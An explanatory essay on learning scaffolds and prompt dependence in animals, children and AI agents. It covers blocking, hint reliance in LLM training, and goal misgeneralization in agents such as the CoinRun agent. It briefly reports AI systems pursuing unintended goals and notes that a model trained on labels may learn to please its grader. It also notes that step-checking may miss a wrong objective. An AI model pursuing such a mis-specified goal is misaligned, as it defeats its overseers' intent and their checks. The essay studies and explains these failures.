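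The average share of a solution that the teacher revealed as a prefix rose from 28.7 to 33.7 percent over the first 100 steps, then fell to 26.7 percent by the end. At step 100, only 130 of the 12,506 problems had no prefix. Unaided success on held-out problems still rose from 28.8 percent at step 80 to 38.3 percent at step 160. Setlur and colleagues had found the same kind of transfer, from problems with prefixes to problems without them, when their model practiced only with prefixes.

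### Advice that does harm

Zhang and colleagues changed parts of AutoScaffold one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They did this only on ALFWorld, and again tested every student without advice.

| Version | Success, percent |
|---|---|
| Full AutoScaffold | 93.9 |
| Advice revised every 20 steps | 90.4 |
| Advice revised every 5 steps | 90.1 |
| No advice | 86.7 |
| Advice allowed in every attempt | 86.0 |
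| Teacher sees only a fixed sample of failures | 85.3 |
| New advice not tested first | 79.8 |
| Fixed set of skill files | 78.6 |

Four of these versions did worse than training with no advice. Leaving out the tests lowered performance by 14.1 points, probably because bad advice then affects a whole type of task for at least ten steps before the teacher can correct it. The effect is surprisingly large for tests of only 30 games, and the table has no margins of error for the changed versions.

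The fixed skill files, taken from SKILL0, did worst, scoring 8.1 points below training without advice. This is not a fair test of SKILL0, which withdraws its files and used a different student. But SKILL0's own student also did poorly without the files when it had kept them throughout training. Advice that helps one learner at one stage can therefore be worse than no advice for another.

Another experiment tested whether revising the advice helped. At several points between steps 20 and 80, the researchers copied the student and trained the copies for another 20 steps with the revised advice, the old advice or none. The revised advice gave the best result every time.

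### When an automatic teacher is worth it

A person can teach without much computing power, but needs time and cannot read thousands of attempts. Peng and colleagues' participants spent about 22 minutes on the whole exercise, and their plans had only a few tasks. A timetable takes almost no resources to run, although its designer may need several trial runs to find a good one. AutoScaffold's fees for GPT-5.5 were between $2.35 and $5.57 per run, but the time spent updating the advice is the larger burden. In mathematics, each update took about 26 minutes, including 21 for testing, so the 34 updates in a 350-step run add about 15 hours.

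A timetable is the easiest to inspect because anyone can read the whole plan before training starts, but it can't respond to a learner that falls behind. A human teacher can respond and answer questions about the plan. An automatic teacher leaves a written record of its advice and reasons, but the record can be incomplete. For one mathematics update, it included which tools the teacher had used but not what they had returned. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the decision, so the tests are better evidence than the explanations.

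The advice is still worth reading. Some of it, such as a reminder to use a lamp's exact name, teaches the game's command format more than how to plan a chore. The teacher can also see the answers to training tasks, so a reviewer should check that its strategies don't reveal those answers.

The case for using a language model as a teacher is strongest when the help needs new content. At step 100 in mathematics, the teacher's changes to the prefixes amounted to four simple rules. If all eight attempts at a problem failed, the teacher revealed another 20 percentage points of the solution when the prefix was short, or 10 when it was longer, up to half the solution. If more than half of the attempts succeeded, it revealed 5 points less, and if all of them succeeded, 10 less. An ordinary program could apply these rules. But no rule about the amount of help would have produced the advice to the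 household agent to use the microwave, because a person or a model had to read the failed attempts first.

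## Why a learner comes to depend on the scaffold

An agent trained with a teacher's advice can do well while it has the advice, then do worse without it than an agent that never had any. The same can happen to dogs that follow a hand and children who follow a pointing finger, even when their teachers rewarded only correct responses. One reason is that when several cues come before the same reward, learning to respond to one can reduce learning about the others, and learners often come to respond to the scaffold.

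### Two cues for one reward

In overshadowing, a learner meets two cues together and one gains control of its behavior at the expense of the other. In blocking, the learner already knows one of the cues, and this keeps the other from gaining control. For example, an animal first learns that a light comes before food, and then a tone is added to the light while food still follows. When the tone later sounds alone, the animal hardly responds. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* points out that the tone may have come before food just as often as in an experiment without the light, so the number of pairings can't explain the result.

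Leon Kamin's blocking experiments of the late 1960s helped prompt Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner to propose a new learning rule in 1972:

ΔV_i = α_i × (λ − ΣV)

V_i is how strongly cue *i* predicts the reward, and α_i is how fast the learner learns about that cue. The maximum strength the reward can support is λ, here set to 1. ΣV is the total strength of all cues present. The difference in parentheses is the prediction error, or how surprising the reward is. All the cues share one error, so a cue can gain strength only from the part of the reward that the others do not yet predict.

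Suppose a trainer makes a gesture and says a new word at the same moment, and the dog learns about the gesture at a rate of 0.4 and about the word at a rate of 0.1. The table shows the strength of each cue after each rewarded trial.

| Trial | Error at the start | Gesture | Word | Word, if taught alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
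| 4 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| After many | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The gesture ends with 0.8 of the total strength and the word with 0.2, in proportion to their learning rates. If the trainer taught the word alone, its strength would pass 0.2 on the third trial. If the dog knew the gesture perfectly before the trainer introduced the word, the error would be 0 from the start, and the word would gain no strength however many trials followed.

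The rule also suggests why fading helps. In the version in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, a less intense cue adds less to the prediction, and the learner learns about it more slowly. Suppose the trainer makes the gesture half as intense once the dog has learned the combination. The prediction falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4 to be split between the two cues. If the trainer continues at this level until the error is gone, the word's strength doubles to 0.4. Halving the gesture's intensity again and repeating the training raises the word's strength to 0.64. The dog also becomes more sensitive to the gesture, whose strength rises to 1.2 and then 1.44. Fields and colleagues saw something similar when their pigeons first came to respond to dimmer shades of red.

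### What the rule leaves out

Rescorla and Wagner's rule describes experiments in which food arrives regardless of what the animal does. If a dog stays standing when it hears "down" and gets no food, the rule weakens the word's association with food, even though the dog hasn't found out whether lying down would have earned it. Enquist and colleagues' equations avoid this problem by giving lying down and standing separate values. But in their basic form, the equations treat everything the dog perceives as a single situation, so they can't divide credit between a gesture and a word. A model of prompting needs a value for each action under each cue, and a single prediction error shared by all the cues.

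Removing a prompt suddenly is riskier than the rule implies, because the dog has to lie down to earn food. Without the gesture, the dog in the example has only the word to prompt it, at a strength of 0.2. The word would reach 0.8 within 14 trials if food came whether or not the dog lay down, but a dog that mostly stays standing gets few chances to learn. If the trainer instead halves the gesture twice before removing it, the combined strength of the word and gesture never falls below 0.6, so the dog is more likely to keep lying down and earning food.

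The rule also treats everything in a trial as simultaneous, so it can't explain why a word gains more control when the trainer says it a few seconds before the gesture. And it assumes that the learner notices every cue, although a learner with an easy prompt to follow may stop paying attention to anything else.

Ralph Miller proposed a different explanation, the comparator hypothesis, in which cues compete when the animal responds rather than when it learns. If he is right, a dog that ignores the word in a probe may have learned more about the word than its behavior shows. The trainer would still have to deal with the failure, but the dog might need less further teaching than the rule suggests.

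### Dogs taught with a word and a gesture together

Hearing Dogs for Deaf People, a British charity, trains its dogs with a spoken word and a hand signal at the same time. Each dog then goes to a person who may be able to use only one of the two cues. Gibsone, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Visual and Auditory Elements of a Compound Stimulus*, tested how well this works with 12 pet dogs belonging to the charity's trainers.

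Gibsone taught each dog to touch an upside-down cup when she said "cup" and gave a hand signal. Training continued until the dog had responded correctly 40 times in a row, and later stages mixed in a second command, "down". In the test, she gave the word alone 100 times and the hand signal alone 100 times, among 400 trials with combined signals. The dogs responded correctly to the combined "cup" signal 90 percent of the time, to the word alone 66 percent, and to the hand signal alone 56 percent.

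Individual dogs varied widely around these averages. Fizz responded to 97 percent of the words and 25 percent of the hand signals, while Scout responded to 25 percent of the words and 88 percent of the hand signals. Eight dogs did better with the word and four with the hand signal. G. S. Reynolds found a similar split in 1961, when he trained two pigeons to peck at a white triangle on a red disk. When Reynolds showed them the triangle and the red disk separately, one pecked almost only at the triangle and the other almost only at the red disk.

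The average dog was correct only 76 percent of the time, even with the signal it followed better. Gibsone never rewarded the dogs for responding to a single signal. The lack of reward could have discouraged them, but their success was already low in the first set of trials and stayed about the same. She also gave the signals herself and knew the right answers, so her body could have given the dogs other cues, even though she wore a baseball cap low over her face.

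The experiment can't distinguish overshadowing from blocking, because the dogs had different histories. Fizz had done agility training, in which dogs often can't see their handlers, so he may already have learned to listen more than look. Either way, if the charity doesn't know which signal a future owner will use, it should plan to train the dog further with that signal alone.

### Pointing at the answer or exaggerating it

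A teacher who wants a child to tell Q from O can point at the Q or draw its tail much too long. The long tail is a within-stimulus prompt, which exaggerates the feature that distinguishes the two letters. A child who relies on it is already looking at the right part of the Q when the teacher shrinks the tail to its usual size. Pointing is an extra-stimulus prompt, which the teacher adds beside the answer. A child who follows the finger may have learned nothing about the tail by the time the teacher stops pointing.

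Schreibman (1975), in *Effects of within-stimulus and extra-stimulus prompting on discrimination learning in autistic children*, compared the two kinds of prompt. Niland (2023), in *An Assessment of Digital Stimulus Prompts to Teach Conditional Discriminations*, describes the procedure. Six children had to point to one of two pictures and to press a bar after one sound but not another. The exaggerated prompt made the correct picture larger and more intense, or the correct sound louder. The added prompt was a pointing finger that gradually moved farther from the picture, or a buzzer that played at the same time as the sound.

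The children usually failed to learn without a prompt. They always failed with the added prompts, and usually learned with the exaggerated ones, whether the task involved pictures or sounds. Schreibman had first taught the children to respond to the finger and the buzzer, which, by Rescorla and Wagner's rule, would block learning about the pictures and sounds.

Added prompts can also harm non-autistic children's learning. In 1976, Robert Koegel and Arnold Rincover taught non-autistic children to choose by color, then used the colors as prompts in four new tasks. These children learned fewer tasks than a similar group that worked by trial and error. Autistic children taught with the colors did even worse, and generally kept responding to the color as it faded. When the researchers stopped using the prompts, both autistic and non-autistic children learned tasks they had failed with them, though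 some of this success could have come from the extra practice. This result also conflicts with Schreibman's finding that children usually failed without prompts, perhaps because her tasks were harder.

Researchers at the time thought that many autistic children were overselective, meaning that they responded to only one of several cues present together. Schreibman, Charlop and Koegel (1982), in *Teaching Autistic Children to Use Extra-Stimulus Prompts*, tested whether this could change. Four autistic children had failed to learn a complex visual task, both by trial and error and with a pointing prompt that was gradually removed. After the researchers taught them to respond to two cues at once, all four could learn with the help of a pointing prompt. So whether a child comes to depend on a prompt depends partly on whether the child has already learned to respond to more than one cue at a time.

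Later experiments mostly support exaggeration, but less strongly. Niland summarizes a 1978 study by Wolfe and Cuvo, who taught letters to 24 people with intellectual disabilities. Making the important parts of the letters bold helped more of them than pointing did, and those who learned both ways needed fewer trials with the bold letters. In Niland's own experiment, a tablet either made the right picture move or pointed to it. Both prompts worked about equally well for two autistic children, and neither worked for a third. Movement shows a child where to touch but not which part of the picture matters, so it may work much like pointing.

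Exaggeration takes more preparation, since Schreibman needed five versions of her pictures. It also requires the teacher to know which feature the child should use. Etzel and LeBlanc objected in 1979 that an experimenter can't decide in advance which feature will control the final behavior. For example, a child could learn to recognize the Q by its overall shape instead of its tail.

### Pictures beside words

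Picture books add a prompt, the picture, next to almost every word a child is meant to read. Lewis and Cariveau (2025), in *Remediation of the picture‐text problem for learners exhibiting reading deficits*, studied the effect in six children in the first to third grades who most needed reading help in their classes. The researchers chose words that the children could not read but whose pictures they could name, which set up the conditions for blocking.

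Each child read three short books, each with four new words. One book showed a picture of the new word on the page, and another had no such pictures. The third showed four pictures at the top of each page with the words printed below them, so the child had to find the matching word to know which picture to use. After each reading, the child tried to read the new words from a plain page. The table shows how many sessions each child needed to read all four correctly that day and again on the next school day.

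| Child | One picture | No pictures | Four labeled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beau | Not learned | 8 | 8 |
| Avina | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Holly | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Jalani | Not learned in 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Salem | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ivy | 6 | 4 | 4 |

With one picture, the children seemed to read very well. Jalani read every new word correctly in all but one of the seven sessions, but could not reliably read the words afterwards. Without pictures, no child read every word correctly in the book, but all six learned the words. When the researchers gave Beau and Jalani the labeled pictures for the words they had not learned, Beau learned them in two more sessions and Jalani in one.

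The labeled pictures are also an added prompt, but a child has to look at the word to use them. They worked at least as well as no pictures for five of the six children. The children also preferred them, choosing books without pictures only 3 times out of 30. Each child tried each kind of book with only one set of words, so differences between the words could explain some of the results, including Holly's slow progress with the labeled pictures.

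### Measuring how much a solution depends on a hint

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* introduces hint reliance, a measure of how much a language model's correct solutions depend on a hint. A language model gives a probability to any text, so a program can take a correct solution that the model wrote with a hint and calculate how likely the model was to write the same solution without it. For a solution τ to problem *q* with hint *h*:

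reliance(τ) = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

A reliance of 0 means the solution is equally likely with or without the hint. A reliance of 2.3 means the hint makes it ten times as likely. The hint's reliance, ρ, is the average reliance of all the correct solutions the model writes with it.

Let p_h be the model's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. Then

ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

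The first term measures how much the hint raises success. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions the model writes. It is never negative, and it is 0 if the mix stays the same. The equation holds because the probability of a particular correct solution is the success rate multiplied by that solution's share of the successes. Dividing its probability with the hint by its probability without the hint, taking the logarithm and averaging gives the two terms.

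Suppose a model can solve an equation in two ways, and a hint suggests factoring. For simplicity, each method has only one possible written solution.

| Solution | Probability with the hint | Probability without it | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 40% | 5% | 2.08 |
| Quadratic formula | 10% | 5% | 0.69 |
| Either | 50% | 10% | 1.80 on average |

Factoring accounts for 80 percent of the correct solutions with the hint, so the average is 0.8 × 2.08 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 1.80. The higher success rate contributes log(50/10) = 1.61 of this, and the shift toward factoring contributes the other 0.19, which is D.

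Because D is never negative, the reliance sets a minimum for success without the hint:

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

In the example, this guarantees at least 8 percent, and the true figure is 10 percent. If a model succeeds half the time with a hint, a reliance of 1 guarantees that it will succeed at least about 18 percent of the time without the hint, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only about 0.3 percent.

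This minimum applies to the model that wrote the solutions, before it learns from them, and doesn't predict the effect of training on them. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts alone and half the time with a hint, the reliance is at least log 500, or 6.2, however good the hint is. Hints that help a model solve the hardest problems therefore always have high reliance, but the model can still learn from them. Setlur and colleagues' model learned to solve problems alone after practicing only with prefixes, although it would probably have been very unlikely to write the same continuations without them.

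### Training a second model to give better hints

In the system that the researchers built around this measure, called HiLL, one language model writes hints for another. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and a correct solution, and writes four hints. The solver makes eight attempts with each. The hint writer's reward for each hint is

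P(mixed) × e^(−r / 0.3)

P(mixed) is the probability that a group is mixed, given the success rate with the hint. *r* is the measured reliance, and negative values count as 0. The solver then trains on the attempts made with the best hint, and the hint writer trains on the rewards for all four hints.

HiLL divides each solution's reliance by its length, so that long solutions do not count as more dependent just because they are long. The penalty still favors some hints over others, but because of this division it does not guarantee a minimum success rate. For example, a solution of 1,000 words or pieces of words with a total reliance of 5 has an *r* of only 0.005, which lowers the hint writer's reward by less than 2 percent.

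The researchers trained two solvers and tested them without hints. The table shows average percentage scores on mathematics and on two tests of other subjects.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| No hints | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Hints from an outside model (Scaf-GRPO) | 21.5 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
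| Hints the solver writes itself (SAGE) | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

Hints from an outside model did no better in mathematics than no hints. The reliance penalty added 0.9 and 1.5 points to the two solvers' mathematics scores. These gains are small and appear to come from single training runs, though both solvers also improved on the other subjects. The scores for the other training methods come from an earlier paper, so the comparison between the two versions of HiLL is more reliable than comparisons with those methods.

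Each HiLL training step also took 3.8 times as long as an ordinary training step for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model. The researchers did not compare the methods with equal computing time, so we don't know whether ordinary training could have caught up with more attempts.

The solver's reliance on hints rose steadily during training without the penalty but stayed low with it. A stronger penalty lowered reliance further but rescued fewer failed problems. All three penalty strengths tried with the Llama model gave better final results than no penalty.

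Even the wording that introduces a hint can matter. When the input included a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", the solver tended to begin with "Given the hint", which it would hardly ever write without one. The researchers therefore added the hint with no introduction. But *POPE*'s model did worse alone after being instructed not to repeat or mention the partial solution. The two findings are compatible, because a model working alone can still restate a useful idea but has no reason to refer to a hint.

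The penalty also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. One problem asks for the path traced by the point where two moving lines cross. Without the penalty, the hint writer used 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations, and three of the solver's eight attempts succeeded. With the penalty, it wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the solver express the crossing point using a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, and one of eight attempts succeeded.

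Another short hint is seriously flawed because it comes close enough to the answer to let the solver guess it. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint gives the result as "just above 25", and the correct answer is exactly 25. HiLL is supposed to reject hints that give away the answer, but dividing by length may help such hints escape the penalty. A leaked answer may greatly raise the probability of one number at the end of a solution, but that increase looks small when the program averages it over a thousand words.

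### Help that is easier to remove

A scaffold is safer when the learner has to pay attention to the relevant feature to use it. A child who matches words to find the right picture is already practicing part of reading, unlike a child who names a single picture.

Leaving the decisive step to the learner also helps. For example, a hint can suggest factoring without stating the factors. However, weaker hints lead to more failures. If a hint raises the learner's success rate to one in eight, about 66 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures, compared with 98 percent at three in eight. If a learner still fails every time, the teacher may have to reveal more of the solution at first.

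Engineers can sometimes keep the scaffold out of the learner's observations, as Yoon and colleagues did with LURE's teaching rod. In self-distillation, only the teacher's copy of the model receives the hint. This prevents the learner from using the scaffold as a cue, but the learner can still depend on the scaffold's effects. Yoneda and colleagues' robot never senses the force on its shoulders directly, yet it would fall if the force disappeared before its legs could keep it upright.

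## Testing which cue is in control, and repairing the training

Removing a known scaffold shows whether the learner still needs it, but a teacher has to search for a spurious cue.

### Four children and a missing cue

Arnold Rincover and Robert Koegel showed how to find the cue that controls a behavior in *Setting Generality and Stimulus Control in Autistic Children* (1975). They taught ten autistic children a new behavior in a treatment room, such as following a simple spoken instruction, then tested each child in a different place. Four of the ten did not respond there at all.

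Rincover and Koegel tested whether these four children were relying on something in the treatment room that was missing from the new place. They brought in features of the original lessons and watched for the behavior to return. For one child, the missing cue was a hand movement the trainer had made while teaching. For another, it was the table and chairs. Horner, Bellamy and Colvin (1984), in *Responding in the Presence of Nontrained Stimuli*, explain that these children followed the instruction only when the irrelevant cue came with it.

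All four children responded correctly in the new place once they had their cue. Rincover and Koegel then used a reversal design, removing the cue and later restoring it. When the cue is a table, a child who starts responding after it arrives may just have got used to the new place. If the child stops when the table is removed and starts again when it returns, the table is a much better explanation.

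Ten children are too few to show how common the problem is. With four failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The six children who responded in the new place may also have relied on an irrelevant cue, if both places contained it.

### The questioner's head

The cue can also come from the tester. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission of experts had other people question him while his owner was away. He still answered correctly, and the commission found no trickery.

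The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and hardly ever right when the questioner did not. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when it reached the right number. When Pfungst leaned forward without asking anything, Hans began to tap.

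Switching questioners had not exposed the cue, because every new questioner gave it too. A better precaution is to use a tester who does not know the right answer, or to keep the tester out of sight. For example, a dog trainer could stay in another room, play a recording of "down" to the dog, and watch it through a camera.

### Tests in order

Suppose a dog lies down at the word "down" in the kitchen, but the trainer suspects that it relies on a hand movement or the mat instead of the word. The trainer can start with the simplest test and try others only as needed.

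The trainer first tests the dog without the scaffold. If the dog lies down while the trainer's hands are still, it does not need the hand movement, but it may still need the mat. If it stays standing, it may depend on the hand movement, be tired, or never have learned the behavior well. Ordinary trials with the hand movement, before and after the test, help separate these explanations. *Beyond intervention into daily life* (Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about therapy for autistic children. A child who lacks a skill at home may not have transferred it from the clinic, or may never have learned it there, so researchers need to measure it in both places.

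Next, the trainer changes the place and the person, preferably one at a time. If the dog fails in the park, something about the kitchen probably mattered, but the trainer doesn't yet know what. The park may also prompt a stronger habit, such as looking for squirrels. If the dog succeeds, the trainer can rule out only the cues the park lacks. Horner and colleagues therefore warn against treating success in one new setting as proof that the right cue is in control.

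Once the trainer suspects that the dog is following an unintended cue, the next test is to set that cue against the intended one. If the dog also knows "sit", the trainer can say "sit" beside the mat. If the dog lies down, it is following the mat rather than the word. This test shows which cue is stronger, but not that the weaker one has no effect.

Finally, the trainer restores only the suspected cue by standing next to the mat and saying nothing. The table shows how three dogs would behave if each followed a simple rule.

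| Trial | Dog that follows the word | Dog that follows the mat | Dog that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, at the mat | Lies down | Lies down | Lies down |
| Word, away from the mat | Lies down | Stands | Stands |
| Silence, at the mat | Stands | Lies down | Stands |
| Silence, away from the mat | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Bringing the mat to the park and saying "down" would make all three dogs lie down. This would show that the mat matters to the second and third dogs, but only the silent trial distinguishes those two from each other. Restoring a table and chairs along with a spoken instruction has the same limit.

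### Reading the errors

The pattern of a learner's mistakes can suggest which cue to test. Horner and colleagues describe four patterns, mostly from teaching people with disabilities.

| Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A student crosses the street whenever someone else starts to cross | An irrelevant cue controls the behavior |
| A boy who has learned to ask for things with hand signs still grabs and yells | An older habit is stronger in that situation |
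| A worker puts any electronic part with a red stripe where only the red, blue and brown one belongs | Only part of the right cue controls the behavior |
| A student pushes the lever on a vending machine that needs a pull | The lessons covered too few versions of the movement |

These causes need different repairs. The boy already knew the signs, so more lessons in the original room would probably not have helped. His grabbing and yelling stopped after his teachers taught signing at the times and places where he usually grabbed.

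### When the coin moved

Machine-learning researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for a related failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designer intended.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this result to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

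An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the training program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, so anyone relying on those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

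In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so color controlled its choices more than shape did.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of cheese within one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

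### Looking for the situations that matter

Varying the training works only if the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior often enough in the situations the learner meets. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how often this has to happen.

Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 point for finding the cheese in each maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns at least 0.99 points per maze on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore produce this mouse.

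In two of the researchers' three games, ordinary training on random levels kept teaching agents the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 percent was enough. The required share varies by game, so the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun may not be enough in others.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead chose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible reward on the level − the agent's reward on the level

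A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that selects levels with high regret will therefore keep choosing the mazes that expose the mistake. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this method keeps the agent close to the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, every version they tried taught the agent the right goal in the corner game when only 1 percent of levels exposed the wrong goal.

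The method can still fail. If no available level separates the two goals, the program can succeed only by editing other levels to create one. It also needs a correct reward in those levels and a good estimate of the best possible score. One version estimated this as the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level. In a game with keys and chests, where high scores were hard to reach by chance, this estimate was poor, and one regret-based method did worse than training on random levels.

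A human teacher can use this idea by giving extra practice where the learner falls furthest short of what it could do. The same caution applies, because a teacher who has never seen the learner do well somewhere may underestimate what it could do there.

### Predicting which cue will win

Brown and Young (2026) ran conflict tests on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

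The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted, for about 90 percent of the other pairs, which object it would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The experiments used different objects and training, so a tester should not assume that one kind of feature always matters more.

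Goals from the first stage often survived the second. When both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, much as a known cue blocks learning about another. A tester should therefore look for cues from a learner's earlier training as well as its latest. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The model worked well in these mazes, but the mazes are far simpler than the tasks developers give current language models.

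A language model can bring such associations from training long before the current task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded when it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. But goal-like objects also influenced the agent when they served no purpose. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

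Checking each step may not reveal a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, could make every jump correctly on its way past the coin. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for programs that check intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Correct rewards do not guarantee the right goal either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model trained only on correct labels may learn to predict what its grader would say.

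### How many probes are enough

A learner that passes every probe may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability *p* and the probes are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Probes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
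|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers of probes, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. If one probe fails, the tester needs about 473 probes, instead of about 300, to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. By the same formula, passing through the wall 114 times out of 114 is consistent with stopping there up to 2.6 percent of the time.

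These figures apply only to the situations the tester sampled. Three hundred successes on the kitchen mat are weak evidence that a dog will succeed in the park. If a dog either always succeeds or always fails in a given place, 30 probes in each of ten places count as only ten observations. Even if the dog succeeds in all ten, it could still fail in about a quarter of similar places.

The choice of probes matters as much as their number. If only 1 percent of mazes have cheese outside the corner, 300 random mazes will include about three. A mouse that always runs to the corner could fail all three and still score 99 percent. The tester should choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere and report those results separately.

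A program can probe a policy thousands of times without changing it. Animals and people keep learning during a test and may stop responding if probes never earn a reward, so their teachers usually have to accept more uncertainty about which cue is in control.

### Planning for new situations

In 1977, Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer argued that teachers should plan for a skill to carry over to new situations instead of hoping that it will. They described nine approaches. The first, which they called "train and hope", was the one they wanted to improve on.

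*Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (Arredulfo, McKeown and Morrison, 2026) counts how often researchers used each approach when teaching skills such as sharing and helping. Its table covers 55 studies, many of which used several approaches. "Carry-over" means using a skill in new situations or new forms, and "lasting" means continuing to use it over time.

| Approach | What the teacher does | Studies, for carry-over | Studies, for lasting |
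|---|---|---|---|
| Train and hope | Teaches, then checks what happens | 2 | 17 |
| Common stimuli | Uses people or objects from everyday life in lessons | 40 | – |
| Sequential modification | Repeats the teaching wherever the skill fails to appear | 2 | – |
| Sufficient exemplars | Adds examples until the skill carries over | 0 | – |
| Train loosely | Varies the lessons and accepts varied responses | 8 | – |
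| Natural consequences | Moves from added rewards to everyday ones | – | 23 |
| Unpredictable rewards | Makes it hard to tell when a response will earn a reward | – | 15 |
| Mediation | Teaches a helpful extra response, such as self-instruction | 4 | 8 |
| Train to generalize | Rewards or requests use in new situations | 3 | – |

Arredulfo and colleagues counted the planned use of several examples from the start as a separate approach, and 22 studies used it. That partly explains the zero for sufficient exemplars.

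Using common stimuli, the most popular approach, can solve a problem or hide it. Taking the treatment room's table to every test would have made some of Rincover and Koegel's children look successful without giving the instruction any more control over their behavior. Arredulfo and colleagues advise asking whether the shared feature will still be present in the learner's everyday life. This favors using a classmate, who probably will be, over a therapist's table, which won't.

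### Choosing examples

Horner and colleagues recommend examples that have only the relevant features in common. Each example will contain some irrelevant features, but no irrelevant feature should appear in every example. The teacher should also include cases in which the learner should not respond, especially ones that closely resemble cases in which it should.

In *Choosing Wisely*, Schumacher, Cloe and Shawler divide a concept's features into "must-have" and "can-have" features. A pig must have a round snout and hooves, but it can be pink or muddy. They suggest using at least three examples that all show every must-have feature but vary in their can-have features. A warthog is a useful counterexample because it shares some of a pig's features.

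Three examples chosen at random would often share a spurious cue. Suppose there are 20 irrelevant features, each with an even chance of appearing in any example. A given feature has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three examples, so the chance that at least one feature does is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93 percent. With ten random examples, that chance falls to about 2 percent. A teacher who can use only a few examples should therefore choose ones that differ in their irrelevant features. For instance, the second lesson for "down" could take place outdoors, with a different person and no mat.

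Research supports varying the training examples when the variety covers differences that matter for the task. Schumacher and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Sprague and Horner, who taught teenagers with developmental disabilities to use vending machines. The students did better when the practice machines covered the important differences between machines than when they practiced on one machine or on several that didn't cover those differences. In contrast, Hupp and Mervis found in 1982 that learners named new objects more accurately after seeing the most typical examples than after seeing diverse ones. The tasks may explain the different results, since an unusual vending machine may need a different movement, while an unusual pig still has the same name.

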